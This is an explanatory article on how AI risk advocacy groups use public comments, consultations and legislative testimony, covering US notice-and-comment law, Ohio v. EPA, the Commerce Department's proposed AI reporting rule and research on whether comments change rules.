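# Public comments and hearing testimony by AI risk activists

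## Comments, consultations and hearings, and the AI risk groups that use them

Governments preparing a rule or law often invite outsiders to send written views or speak at a hearing. Companies, trade associations, universities and private citizens have long responded, and in the past few years AI risk groups have joined them. These groups are organizations and volunteers who campaign on the danger that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. They have written to US agencies about reporting rules and chip exports, answered a White House call for ideas on national AI strategy, and testified to legislators in the United States and Canada.

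These invitations differ in what the recipient has the power to change and in what it is obliged to do for the sender afterwards. They look similar to senders because each gives a deadline and an address.

### Four channels

To issue a binding rule, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments from anyone, and explain the rule it adopts. This process is called notice and comment. The agency keeps the comments in the rulemaking's public file, called the docket, and must answer each significant comment, meaning one that raises a point that, if true, could require a change in the rule.

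When an agency publishes a draft rule, commenters can propose changes to it. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the Commerce Department, proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, asked for extra reports after significant unexpected developments and a reporting interval that took account of how long large training runs usually last. An agency can accept or refuse each of these requests separately. It cannot go beyond the powers that Congress gave it, so a request to this bureau for a halt to AI development would not have applied to any part of the rule.

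In a request for information (RFI), officials ask for views on a subject before proposing any rule, and they have no duty to answer. The best-known case in AI is the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which encouraged Americans to send policy ideas by March 15, 2025. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on information technology, has put 10,068 responses online. The plan's stated purpose was to sustain American dominance in AI and spare private innovation "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", so anyone who wanted new requirements was arguing against the request's framing. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan that followed did not bind agencies, unlike three executive orders the president issued alongside it. An answer to an RFI can shift the direction of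 policy before anyone drafts a rule, and can raise almost any subject, but the sender may never learn whether an official read it.

The European Union consultation of most interest to AI risk groups was on the code of practice, a 2025 document that providers of general-purpose AI models may sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act had already set those duties, including the ones on systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Contributors to the code could influence what a company must do in practice to comply, but they could not change the law, and they had no right to an American-style individual reply. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the drafting as a multistakeholder process with independent experts. It also cites the code to support a broad reading of the Act's rules on incident reports, which suggests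 that wording in a voluntary document can carry some weight in later arguments about the law.

Testimony goes to legislators, who can amend a bill, pass it or let it die. A committee or a bill's author can invite witnesses, who usually get more time than members of the public and take questions. Anyone can give public testimony, but it is short, and some legislatures limit it to a name and a position on the bill. Legislators don't have to respond to either kind of testimony. Many parliaments also collect written evidence for their inquiries, which at least gives the sender a public record. The Parliament of Australia, for example, says its committees prefer to publish submissions. A sender can ask the committee to withhold a name or keep the whole text confidential, but the committee can refuse.

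### Three kinds of sender

The three volunteer groups all use the name PauseAI. PauseAI is a federation of national chapters. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 essay and funding appeal by two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, recounts its history. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI on a Discord chat server in 2023, and it has since spent under $600,000 and organized groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI UK is one of its chapters and costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership and says it has over 50 local groups in 25 states. All three groups pay some staff, but unpaid members, most of them new to politics, do much of the writing and visiting.

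Professional advocacy groups employ people to draft positions and deal with officials. MIRI, founded in 2000, is the oldest of the groups relevant here. ControlAI, with fewer than 15 people, briefs legislators on extinction risk from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) works on US state and federal bills, the EU's AI Act and proposals at the United Nations. Encode is a small American team that supports specific bills, and Americans for Responsible Innovation advocates federal AI policy. The groups are not entirely independent of one another, since FLI is one of Encode's funders.

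Professional groups, like volunteer ones, mobilize citizens. ControlAI says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials in support of a ban on superintelligence.

Former AI laboratory employees who testify as individuals have no members and no common program. Legislators want to hear what they saw inside the companies. The press report *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency rules* describes a US Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on AI oversight where William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell, a former Google research scientist, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, testified. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board but was never on its staff, also testified. Not all such witnesses are AI risk activists. Mitchell, for example, is known mainly for work on the harms of present systems.

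### What they ask for

The demands run from a worldwide halt to duties of disclosure.

MIRI wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which drew on MIRI's research, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a more detailed plan, with a coalition led by the United States and China, caps on training computation, and tracking of AI chips to verify compliance.

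PauseAI asks for an international agreement to pause the most powerful systems until there is clear consensus that developers can build and govern them safely. Narrow tools, such as those for medical diagnosis, would be exempt. In PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, its UK chapter stresses that it does not want Britain to stop alone. In an earlier version of the proposal, PauseAI (2024) held that individual countries could and should act right away, above all the United States or California, but conceded that no country would accept the competitive loss for long unless others followed. That version covered models more powerful than GPT-4, for instance any trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

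PauseAI UK also campaigns for a law that would make developers liable for harm done with their systems. PauseAI US seeks a treaty too, but in a 2025 volunteer appeal the group also called for federal and state safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). ControlAI wants the same prohibition, and its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) also proposes a US regulator to license developers of frontier models.

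Instead of a halt, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) recommended targeted safeguards, such as requiring AI developers with government contracts to show that their most advanced models resist use in making weapons of mass destruction. The group also defends states' freedom to legislate. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie objected on its behalf to a federal draft that would override state laws on AI models. Encode asks for transparency about the risks of the most capable systems and for outside audits of developers' safety practices. It was a formal sponsor of California's SB 53, a frontier AI bill, meaning one that places safety duties on the developers of the most capable models.

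Groups tailor what they say to the reader, so a submission is a poor guide to a group's full demands. MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* told the White House that AI threatens human existence, but it presented its recommendations as useful regardless of what the reader thought of that danger.

### What they hope to gain

The most direct aim of comments and testimony is to change the text of a bill. PauseAI UK sent written evidence to the parliamentary committee on the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and is promoting an amendment under which the government's AI Security Institute would be notified of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. According to Encode's *Our values and priorities*, industry lobbying removed an audit requirement from the California bill, so Encode lobbied to include one in an Illinois bill, which has since become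 law.

Advocates can also cite submissions later. In August 2024 Saunders and another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a letter about SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53. The governor vetoed the bill, but nearly seven months after the letter was written, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the letter to the White House to support a claim that AI companies are poorly defended against theft by foreign states. MIRI seems to have had later use in mind when it commented on a US rule about chip exports. In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), MIRI says that its points, including the role of a coordinated pause, apply to export policy in general.

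This work can also build contacts with officials and politicians. ControlAI ended its response to the White House by offering to be a resource and answer questions, an offer that occasionally leads to further contact. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes lobbying as emailing politicians, meeting them and staying in touch. PauseAI UK sent every MP a memo before a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches, and it considers the resulting relationships useful for its amendments.

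The groups also plan for press attention, though they connect it much more with protests and open letters than with consultation papers. PauseAI notes that even small protests can get very good coverage because the subject is new.

Volunteer groups benefit from the practice itself. PauseAI Australia answered a government consultation in 2025, and three of its volunteers sent their own submissions. PauseAI US held a conference in Washington in April 2026. Its announcement, *PauseCon US*, promised workshops on how to meet with Congress, followed by real meetings. In a comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one volunteer admits to feeling unsuited to advocacy by both temperament and skill, and mentions that experienced members will sit in on a first meeting with a politician.

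The volunteer groups' larger aim is to change what politicians think they can safely support. PauseAI US expects most of its effect to come from making milder safety measures more acceptable, with the treaty as its opening demand. Da Rui and Fournes argue that legislators who already accept the danger still do nothing because no voters press them, and they cite a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They answer the objection that a flood of clumsy letters persuades nobody by saying that experts make the argument, while the letters show how many voters care enough to write. One politician's remark is weak evidence for their view, and they are raising money for the approach. Their reasoning is also about elected politicians, and it does not easily apply to agency officials, who must respond to a docket but do not face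 election.

### What counts as influence

A submission's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had sent it. Much of what groups list as success does not meet this strict definition without further evidence.

PauseAI Australia marks the announcement of an Australian AI Safety Institute in December 2025 as one of its three main policy goals achieved. The chapter had sent its consultation response in September. The timing is equally consistent with the volunteers having persuaded the government and with the government having decided on the institute without them. PauseAI UK points to a similar sequence. In August 2025 over 60 British politicians signed the group's open letter, which complained that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments. *TIME* magazine reported at the same time that the AI Security Institute had received no access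 to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later Google did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have been responding to the letter, the *TIME* article or the institute's own requests, or it may have already decided to give access.

Under the same definition, a group can also have an effect that nobody sees. An organizer for PauseAI US says one reason to lobby Congress is that silence would leave the debate to those who want an all-out race to build human-level AI. If so, the lobbying could matter even in a year when no law changes, because it might have prevented changes the group opposes. The terms of a consultation can also hide influence. ControlAI's response to the White House includes a statement, required of all participants, that the government may reuse its contents without attribution, so an official could have copied a paragraph without leaving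 any trace of its source.

Influence is also hard to attribute when several groups make the same argument. If ten groups make the same point and an agency adopts it, removing any one submission would probably have changed nothing, but removing all ten might have changed the outcome. So it matters whether a claim of influence is about one group or everyone who made the argument.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, where witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and FLI then testified. Even if the committee would never have taken up the subject without ControlAI, that would not show that the testimony changed any Canadian law.

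## What a US agency must do with a comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 established the notice-and-comment procedure, which is now in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The agency's notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, must name the legal authority for the rule and give either the rule's text or a description of the issues. Comments can be "written data, views, or arguments", and the agency must consider what is relevant in them. It can explain the final rule in a short general statement of basis and purpose, and it must usually publish the rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

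Section 553 doesn't require agencies to reply to comments. Judges added that requirement, relying on another section of the Act that lets courts overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". They reasoned that an agency hasn't properly explained a rule if it ignored a serious objection to it. In 1977, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule against a processor of smoked whitefish, partly because the Food and Drug Administration had never answered comments that the required heating would make the fish unsaleable.

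An agency must respond only to significant comments, and courts tend to find significance in technical material. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) sort arguments into those based on expertise, those about balancing competing interests, and those based on a community's own experience. They conclude that judges generally hold agencies accountable only for ignoring expertise or competing interests, while members of the public mostly write from experience. Both work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which wants wider participation, and they regard this mismatch as a defect of the system. If they are right, a parent's letter about fearing for her children's future puts very little legal pressure on an agency.

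### From filing to final rule

Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a chapter for law students, explains that an agency has usually worked on a rule for a long time before it publishes a notice. A commenter is therefore responding to a draft that officials have already put effort into.

Filing a comment is easy. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for AI developers in the Federal Register (2024), it opened docket BIS-2024-0047 on regulations.gov and took comments from September 11 to October 11. Comments were public by default. A company with business secrets had to file two versions, a confidential one with a file name beginning "BC" and a public one with a file name beginning "P".

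Officials then sort the comments. Reeve Bull, then research director of a federal body that studies agency procedure, described the process in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*. Most agencies have software that groups identical and nearly identical comments, so nobody has to read every copy of a form letter. Most proposals draw too few comments to need it. Steven Balla, a political scientist on the same panel, said the usual number is a few dozen, and at most a couple of hundred. Staff, or contractors for a large docket, break the comments up by issue and draft a response to each issue. One response may answer many commenters without naming them. The responses go into the explanation that accompanies the final rule or into a separate document.

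Some agencies have begun to use AI for parts of rulemaking. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to pick out regulations for repeal. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. In January 2026 *ProPublica* reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Gemini, Google's language model. Section 553 requires an agency to consider comments but doesn't specify who or what must read them, so a language model could presumably do the first sorting. The legal danger, as with a hurried contractor, would be that a summary leaves out a comment's main point and the agency issues the rule without answering it.

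An agency can change its proposal in response to comments, but the final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, meaning that interested people could have anticipated the change and commented on it. The Commerce proposal required quarterly reports and invited views on that schedule and on alternatives, so the department could have moved to annual reports without asking the public again. It could not have turned the reporting rule into a licensing system for AI models, because nobody reading the notice would have known to argue for or against one. To do that, the department would have had to publish a new proposal, assuming it had the legal power to require licenses.

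### The objection in *Ohio v. EPA*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows that leaving one point unanswered can have serious consequences. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to reject more than 20 states' plans for limiting ozone pollution that drifts into neighboring states, and in 2022 it proposed a single federal plan to replace them. To decide how far power plants and factories should cut their emissions, the EPA looked for the level of spending beyond which further cuts would barely improve the air downwind. It assumed that all the states would take part.

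Commenters warned that the EPA's federal plan might not cover some states, because courts could block the EPA from rejecting those states' own plans. The Air Stewardship Coalition, an industry group, wrote that if the EPA acted differently on the state plans, it would have "to conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution". The EPA's final rule included a clause that kept the federal plan in force for whichever states remained, but the EPA did not explain whether the same cuts would still be cost-effective with fewer states. Courts then suspended one rejection after another, until the federal plan could no longer apply to 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

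In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to stop the EPA from enforcing the plan against the states and companies that had sued, while their case continued. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the clause proved the EPA knew about the problem, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation." The EPA had by then published a fuller explanation, but the Court could consider only the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule.

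Justice Barrett's dissent disputed whether anyone had made the objection. She read the coalition's sentence as a complaint that the EPA had proposed its own plan before it finished rejecting the states' plans. EPA staff had read it the same way. They logged it as comment 0518, summarized it as a complaint that the agency was prejudging the outcome, and replied that a legal deadline required them to start early. Barrett also pointed to evidence that the EPA had calculated the cuts from nationwide data and that the number of states covered therefore did not affect them.

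Her reading of comment 0518 seems more natural, yet a single vague sentence, along with some similar comments, helped suspend a major federal rule by one vote. Because the margin was so narrow, a group that wants to be sure of an answer should state its objection explicitly.

The justices looked closely at old comments because courts usually won't hear an objection that nobody raised in time. The Clean Air Act, which governed this case, requires people to raise an objection with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. The majority held that a litigant need not repeat an argument word for word, as long as the agency had notice of its substance. The Administrative Procedure Act has no equivalent provision, but courts usually apply a similar rule to ordinary rulemakings. An agency should have the first chance to fix a mistake, and judges are reluctant to fault it for not answering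 a point that nobody made. Holm and Goodwin found that organized interests send very long comments that appear aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

Suing is of limited use to an AI risk group. To sue, a group must show that the rule has injured it. The companies in *Ohio* could point to compliance costs, which they estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A group that thinks an AI rule is too weak would find it much harder to show an injury of its own. Even if it won, the court couldn't write the stronger rule it wanted, because judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's. The court can send the rule back for a better explanation, and may either leave it in force or suspend it in the meantime. A suspension would leave even less regulation than the weak rule provided.

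### When no answer is due

Much of what governments publish about AI falls outside these duties. In October 2025 the International Trade Administration (2025), part of the Commerce Department, issued a request for information (RFI) about a program to promote exports of American AI. It appeared in the Federal Register and invited "public comment", just as a proposed rule would, but agencies have no duty to respond to comments on an RFI.

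Section 553 also exempts guidance issued as policy statements or as "interpretative rules", which explain how an agency reads existing law. Voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, don't need the procedure because they bind nobody. Agencies often invite comments on such documents anyway and may use what they receive, but a commenter whose point is ignored generally has no claim in court.

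Section 553 does not apply to rules, even binding ones, that involve military or foreign affairs functions or matters relating to government contracts and grants. This affects some AI risk groups' requests, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation's call for safety requirements for AI developers with government contracts. The group would have to rely instead on the separate comment requirement in procurement law.

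An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause", when it finds the procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding with the rule, along with brief reasons. For example, an agency might skip comments on an urgent aircraft safety order because delay could kill people, or on the correction of a typing error because comments would add nothing.

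The Trump administration has tried to use the good-cause exception much more widely. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to look for rules that were plainly unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal them without notice and comment wherever the exception allowed it. The memorandum argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal. This assumes that the agency has read the law correctly, which a commenter might dispute. Courts have generally read the exception narrowly, and an agency that wrongly relies on it can lose the rule, or the repeal, in court. Until someone sues, however, people who want to keep the old rule have no docket in which to object.

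Sometimes an agency issues a rule first and takes comments afterwards. The GAO, Congress's audit office, records that Commerce issued its AI Diffusion Rule, on exports of advanced chips and AI models, as an "interim final rule" in January 2025. Congress had already exempted most export controls from section 553, so Commerce didn't need to claim good cause. The rule was already in effect when MIRI commented on it, although companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security later announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and promised a regulation to formalize the rescission.

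A group that finds no suitable docket can still petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, because section 553 gives interested people that right. If the agency refuses, it normally has to give brief reasons, which is more than the sender of an RFI response can demand.

### One worry, written three ways

The Commerce proposal was an ordinary section 553 rulemaking, so the duty to answer comments would have applied to its final rule. The rule would have covered anyone in the United States who planned, within six months, to train an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations. It would also have covered owners of computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. They would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security by email every quarter. The bureau would then have sent them questions about their training plans, security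 and safety test results, which they would have had 30 days to answer.

Suppose a volunteer fears that a company will train a model that escapes human control before anyone in government knows that it exists. The fear is relevant to the proposal, whose definition of the models concerned includes those that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The volunteer could express it as a slogan:

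> Stop the race to superintelligence before it kills us all!

Or as a general argument:

> AI companies are racing to build systems that they do not know how to control. Leading scientists have warned that such systems could deceive the people who make them. The government needs to know about these systems before it is too late, so please make this rule as strong as possible.

Or as a comment on the threshold:

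> Section 702.7(a)(1)(i) covers any single training run above 10^26 operations but does not add runs together. A company could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later train it further with another 4 × 10^25. The total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but the company would not have to report either run. Companies already train models in stages. In 2023, Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on computer code. Please replace the text with: "Conducting any AI model training run that uses more than 10^25 computational operations and that, together with all earlier training of the same model or of any model from which it derives, brings the total above 10^26." The 10^25 minimum for the new run would spare small firms that make only light adjustments to a large model.

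The bureau would not have had to answer the slogan. The rule was based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that support national defense, and the slogan gives no reason to change what the bureau would collect.

The general argument is relevant, and officials would have had to consider it. But it contains no criticism of the proposal, so they could have addressed it and all similar comments in one sentence noting that some commenters supported strong reporting requirements. A court would be unlikely to require more.

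The bureau would almost certainly have had to give the threshold comment a substantive answer. If the comment is correct, a company could build the kind of model that the rule was meant to catch and never report it. Anyone can check the arithmetic against the proposed text. The bureau had also asked for views on its thresholds, so it could probably have adopted the new wording as a logical outgrowth of the proposal, without a second round of comments.

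The bureau could still have rejected the suggestion on the grounds that a company building on another firm's model may not know how much computation went into it. The bureau might also have preferred to lower the threshold later, since it expected to update its technical conditions as AI advanced. Either reason might well have satisfied a court, but the bureau would have taken a legal risk by keeping the original wording without explaining the gap.

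The three versions express the same fear, and the volunteer can be just as alarmed when writing the threshold comment. But that comment takes more work, and someone has to read the proposed regulation itself, which comes at the end of the notice after several pages of background.

### The comments Commerce received

At least three AI risk groups commented on the real proposal. MIRI asked for extra reports after unexpected developments and a better-timed reporting interval, requests close in form to the threshold comment. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked the bureau in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to expand the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of companies' safety testing. He also wanted a registry of AI chips and a confidential channel through which AI company workers could share information "vital to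 the national defense". That wording fits the Defense Production Act well, but the proposal included neither the registry nor the channel, so the bureau might have needed to issue a new notice before adopting them.

The third group was the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy organization. In an introduction to its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, it argued that only required safety measures or clearer liability would change companies' incentives. Those are requests for Congress, but the comment was meant to help refine the reporting requirements, which the bureau had the power to change.

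Industry groups mostly wanted less reporting. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, proposed reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports, arguing that the bureau had not justified quarterly ones. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds.

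To issue a final rule, the bureau would therefore have had to defend quarterly reporting against people who thought it too frequent and people who thought it missed important events. It could have pointed to its estimates that at most 15 companies, all with ample resources, passed the thresholds and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It had also argued that a regular schedule would give the government timely information while letting companies plan ahead.

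The bureau's proposal rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, mentions the repeal. As of October 2026, the bureau appears not to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. Section 553 requires an agency to explain only the rules it adopts, so the bureau could let the proposal lapse without answering MIRI, the Chamber of Commerce or any other commenter.

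## Evidence on whether comments change rules

A US agency that must answer a significant comment can still refuse the commenter's request. Political scientists have studied how often agencies change rules after receiving comments by comparing proposed rules with the comments and the final rules. Most of these studies find that agencies do make changes, and that businesses get more of what they ask for than other commenters. The studies offer much weaker evidence on whether the comments caused the changes.

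### Do rules move toward the comments?

Early researchers worked with small samples because rulemaking records were hard to get. Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), which covered only a few rules, examined who comments and whose views agencies hear. Businesses were the main participants, and later researchers found the same in most rulemakings.

Commenting frequently doesn't necessarily make a group influential. *Formal procedures, informal processes, accountability and responsiveness in bureaucratic policy making* (West, 2004) examined 42 rules and found that the formal comment procedure did only a limited amount to make agencies responsive. West thought that comments did give officials useful information about what affected groups wanted, and alerted them to conflicts that they then settled through informal political channels.

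Two years later, *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (Yackee, 2006), a study of similar size, analyzed 1,444 interest group comments on forty federal rules. Its findings were more hopeful: commenters could often move a rule closer to what they wanted. West and Yackee asked somewhat different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. West looked at how the formal procedure fits into the bargaining around it, while Yackee tested whether the content of rules changed in the direction commenters preferred.

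A companion study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and other commenters did not. The influence of business also grew as its share of the commenters rose.

Rules with large economic effects might be different, since politicians and journalists watch them more closely. Shapiro tested this idea in *When Will They Listen?* by splitting the comments on 12 such rules from seven agencies into 708 issues. Agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues. When a commenter asked only for clearer language, the agency made a change more than half the time. Agencies made changes in response to 38 percent of requests to change the policy itself, according to a summary by the Mercatus Center, the George Mason University research center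 that published the study.

State evidence is less encouraging than the 38 percent success rate. A study of 1,707 New Jersey regulations, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found agencies "largely immune" to the procedural requirements of rulemaking. But a sample that large presumably includes many routine rules that few people cared about, whereas Shapiro deliberately picked important ones.

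### How researchers measure influence

In the older method, a researcher reads each comment and records whether the sender wants more or less regulation, then records whether the final rule is stricter or looser than the proposal. If rules usually move in the direction most commenters favored, the researcher infers that comments have influence.

This method can detect a change however the agency words it, but it reduces a complicated document to a single direction of change. For example, MIRI wanted the Commerce Department's reporting rule to require extra reports, while CCIA wanted regular reports to be less frequent. If the department had done both, the final rule would have been stricter in one respect and looser in another, and a coder would have had to decide which mattered more.

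Shapiro's method of counting issues avoids that problem by treating each request separately. However, it requires a lot of reading and gives a small correction the same weight as a change worth billions of dollars.

Newer studies use software to match text. For the draft paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) looked for phrases of at least ten words that appear in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Phrases that long rarely match by chance, and excluding the proposal's own text keeps commenters from getting credit for quoting it. The researchers measured success by the number of words in the matching phrases.

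The highest-scoring comment came from the law firm White & Case on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several other organizations. It included a marked-up copy of a whistleblower rule proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which adopted several of the suggested edits. Another high-scoring comment came from Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests. The group pointed out that a rule covered banks' investments but not those of their top employees, and the SEC extended the rule to those employees, as the group had suggested.

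Researchers can measure influence from share prices without reading comments. *Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018) studied price movements within the day for financial firms that had commented on Federal Reserve rules. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) compared comments with private meetings, using share prices in the hours after a rule announcement. If a firm that lobbied gains more than similar firms that did not, investors probably think the rule treats it better than they had expected. This method puts a dollar value on influence, but it can't be used for nonprofits, which have no shares.

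### Wealth and success in financial rulemaking

Carpenter and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments that seven agencies received on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis. The collection covers 239 rulemakings between 2010 and 2018 and is by far the largest among these studies. They set aside letters from individuals, most of which were form letters, and matched 52,672 comments to 5,869 organizations whose finances they could look up.

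Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment. Twelve percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of nonprofits outside banking and industry associations. Nonprofits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, while those that did not comment had about $9 million.

Among companies that commented, richer ones had more of their text reappear in final rules. Earlier researchers had compared businesses with other commenters, rather than large companies with small ones. The link between wealth and success was less clear for nonprofits.

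The researchers then asked why richer companies do better. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things is explained by a third. For publicly traded companies, they tested campaign donations, spending on lobbyists, technical vocabulary and legal citations as possible explanations. Technical vocabulary explained a large share of the link between wealth and success, legal citations explained a smaller share, and the two kinds of political spending explained little. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove causation, since an unmeasured factor could produce both wealth and success.

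Smaller studies of the SEC, which Carpenter and colleagues review, differ on whether money gives commenters more influence. Ban and You (2019) found that when the SEC explained a final rule, it was more likely to name organizations that spent more on lobbying. Rashin (2020) examined thousands of comments to the SEC and found no apparent link between an organization's resources and its ability to secure changes. These findings could both be true, because an agency can name a commenter without making the changes it requested.

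Two other recent studies look beyond financial regulation. Sahn's *Public Comment and Public Policy* (2024) examined local government. Commenters there were unrepresentative of the public in wealth, measured by home ownership, and were also more likely to sway officials. Holm and Goodwin compared the arguments in comments on energy and environmental proposals, but their comparison doesn't show which arguments agencies accepted.

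This work mostly makes the 2006 studies' finding about business more specific, though none of it directly replicates those studies. It suggests that some of business's advantage comes from things money buys. An organization without much money might get some of these in other ways, such as from volunteers with professional training.

### Why the measures can mislead

Judge-Lord, in the *Policy Influence* chapter of his dissertation on pressure campaigns, points out that groups' decisions to mobilize are related to how likely they think they are to succeed. An organization with five employees will probably spend its time on rules where officials seem receptive, so a high success rate partly reflects how well the group predicts what agencies will do. Selection can also lower the success rate, if a group comments on a hopeless rule to prepare for a lawsuit or to show its members that it is active.

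Agencies may also adopt changes they had already planned. Shapiro raises the possibility that agencies "over-propose," asking for more than they want so that they can give something up and look responsive. In Potter's (2013) model, from *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy*, an agency writes a proposal to suit Congress and the president, then adjusts it after hearing from interest groups and uses their feedback to win concessions from Congress and the president. A comment could succeed because it asks for what officials already wanted. It might still matter, because it gives them more justification for the change.

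A related problem with the text-matching studies is that a commenter and an agency can both copy the same phrase from a statute or court decision, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

The docket also leaves out much of the lobbying. West, in *Inside the Black Box*, argues that agencies often make the most important decisions before they publish a proposal, because they need a specific text for people to comment on. Outsiders commonly take part at that stage, but less openly than in the comment period. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, says they can help shape what an agency proposes or keep an issue off its agenda. In the second case, there may be no proposal and no docket for a researcher to study.

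The Federal Reserve's rule on debit card fees, which Carpenter and colleagues describe, shows how this can favor large firms. While developing the rule, officials met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, among others, but with no small banks. An association of community banks later asked the Federal Reserve to require card networks to set separate rates for small banks, but it declined. Someone who read only the comments would see that refusal but not what the large banks had gained in their meetings.

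Lobbying can continue after the comment period, when the White House budget office reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text each agency sent to the White House with the text it finally issued. Lobbying was associated with changes at this stage too. A researcher who compares only the proposal with the final rule could mistakenly credit those changes to comments.

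An invented example shows how much these problems can distort a count. Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 30 days. A small nonprofit asks for five changes:

| Request | Final rule | Result if the nonprofit had not commented |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the deadline to 15 days | Adopted | The same, because officials had already chosen 15 days |
| Cover firms that rent out computing power | Adopted | The same, because a trade association's comment had already persuaded officials |
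| Count near misses as incidents | Adopted | Different, because nobody else noticed the gap |
| "Publish every incident report within ten days of receiving it" | Refused | The same |
| Fine companies that report late | Refused | The same |

Three of the nonprofit's five requests matched the rule, a success rate of 60 percent, but the nonprofit influenced the outcome of only one request, or 20 percent.

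Text matching could make the overstatement worse. If the agency quoted the fourth request in its explanation of the final rule and then rejected it, the software would still count a success, because the phrase is ten words long and was not in the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues' measure would do the same, because it covers both the rule and the agency's explanation. They checked their highest-scoring comments by hand and found real engagement, often with changes in policy, but that doesn't rule out false successes among lower-scoring comments.

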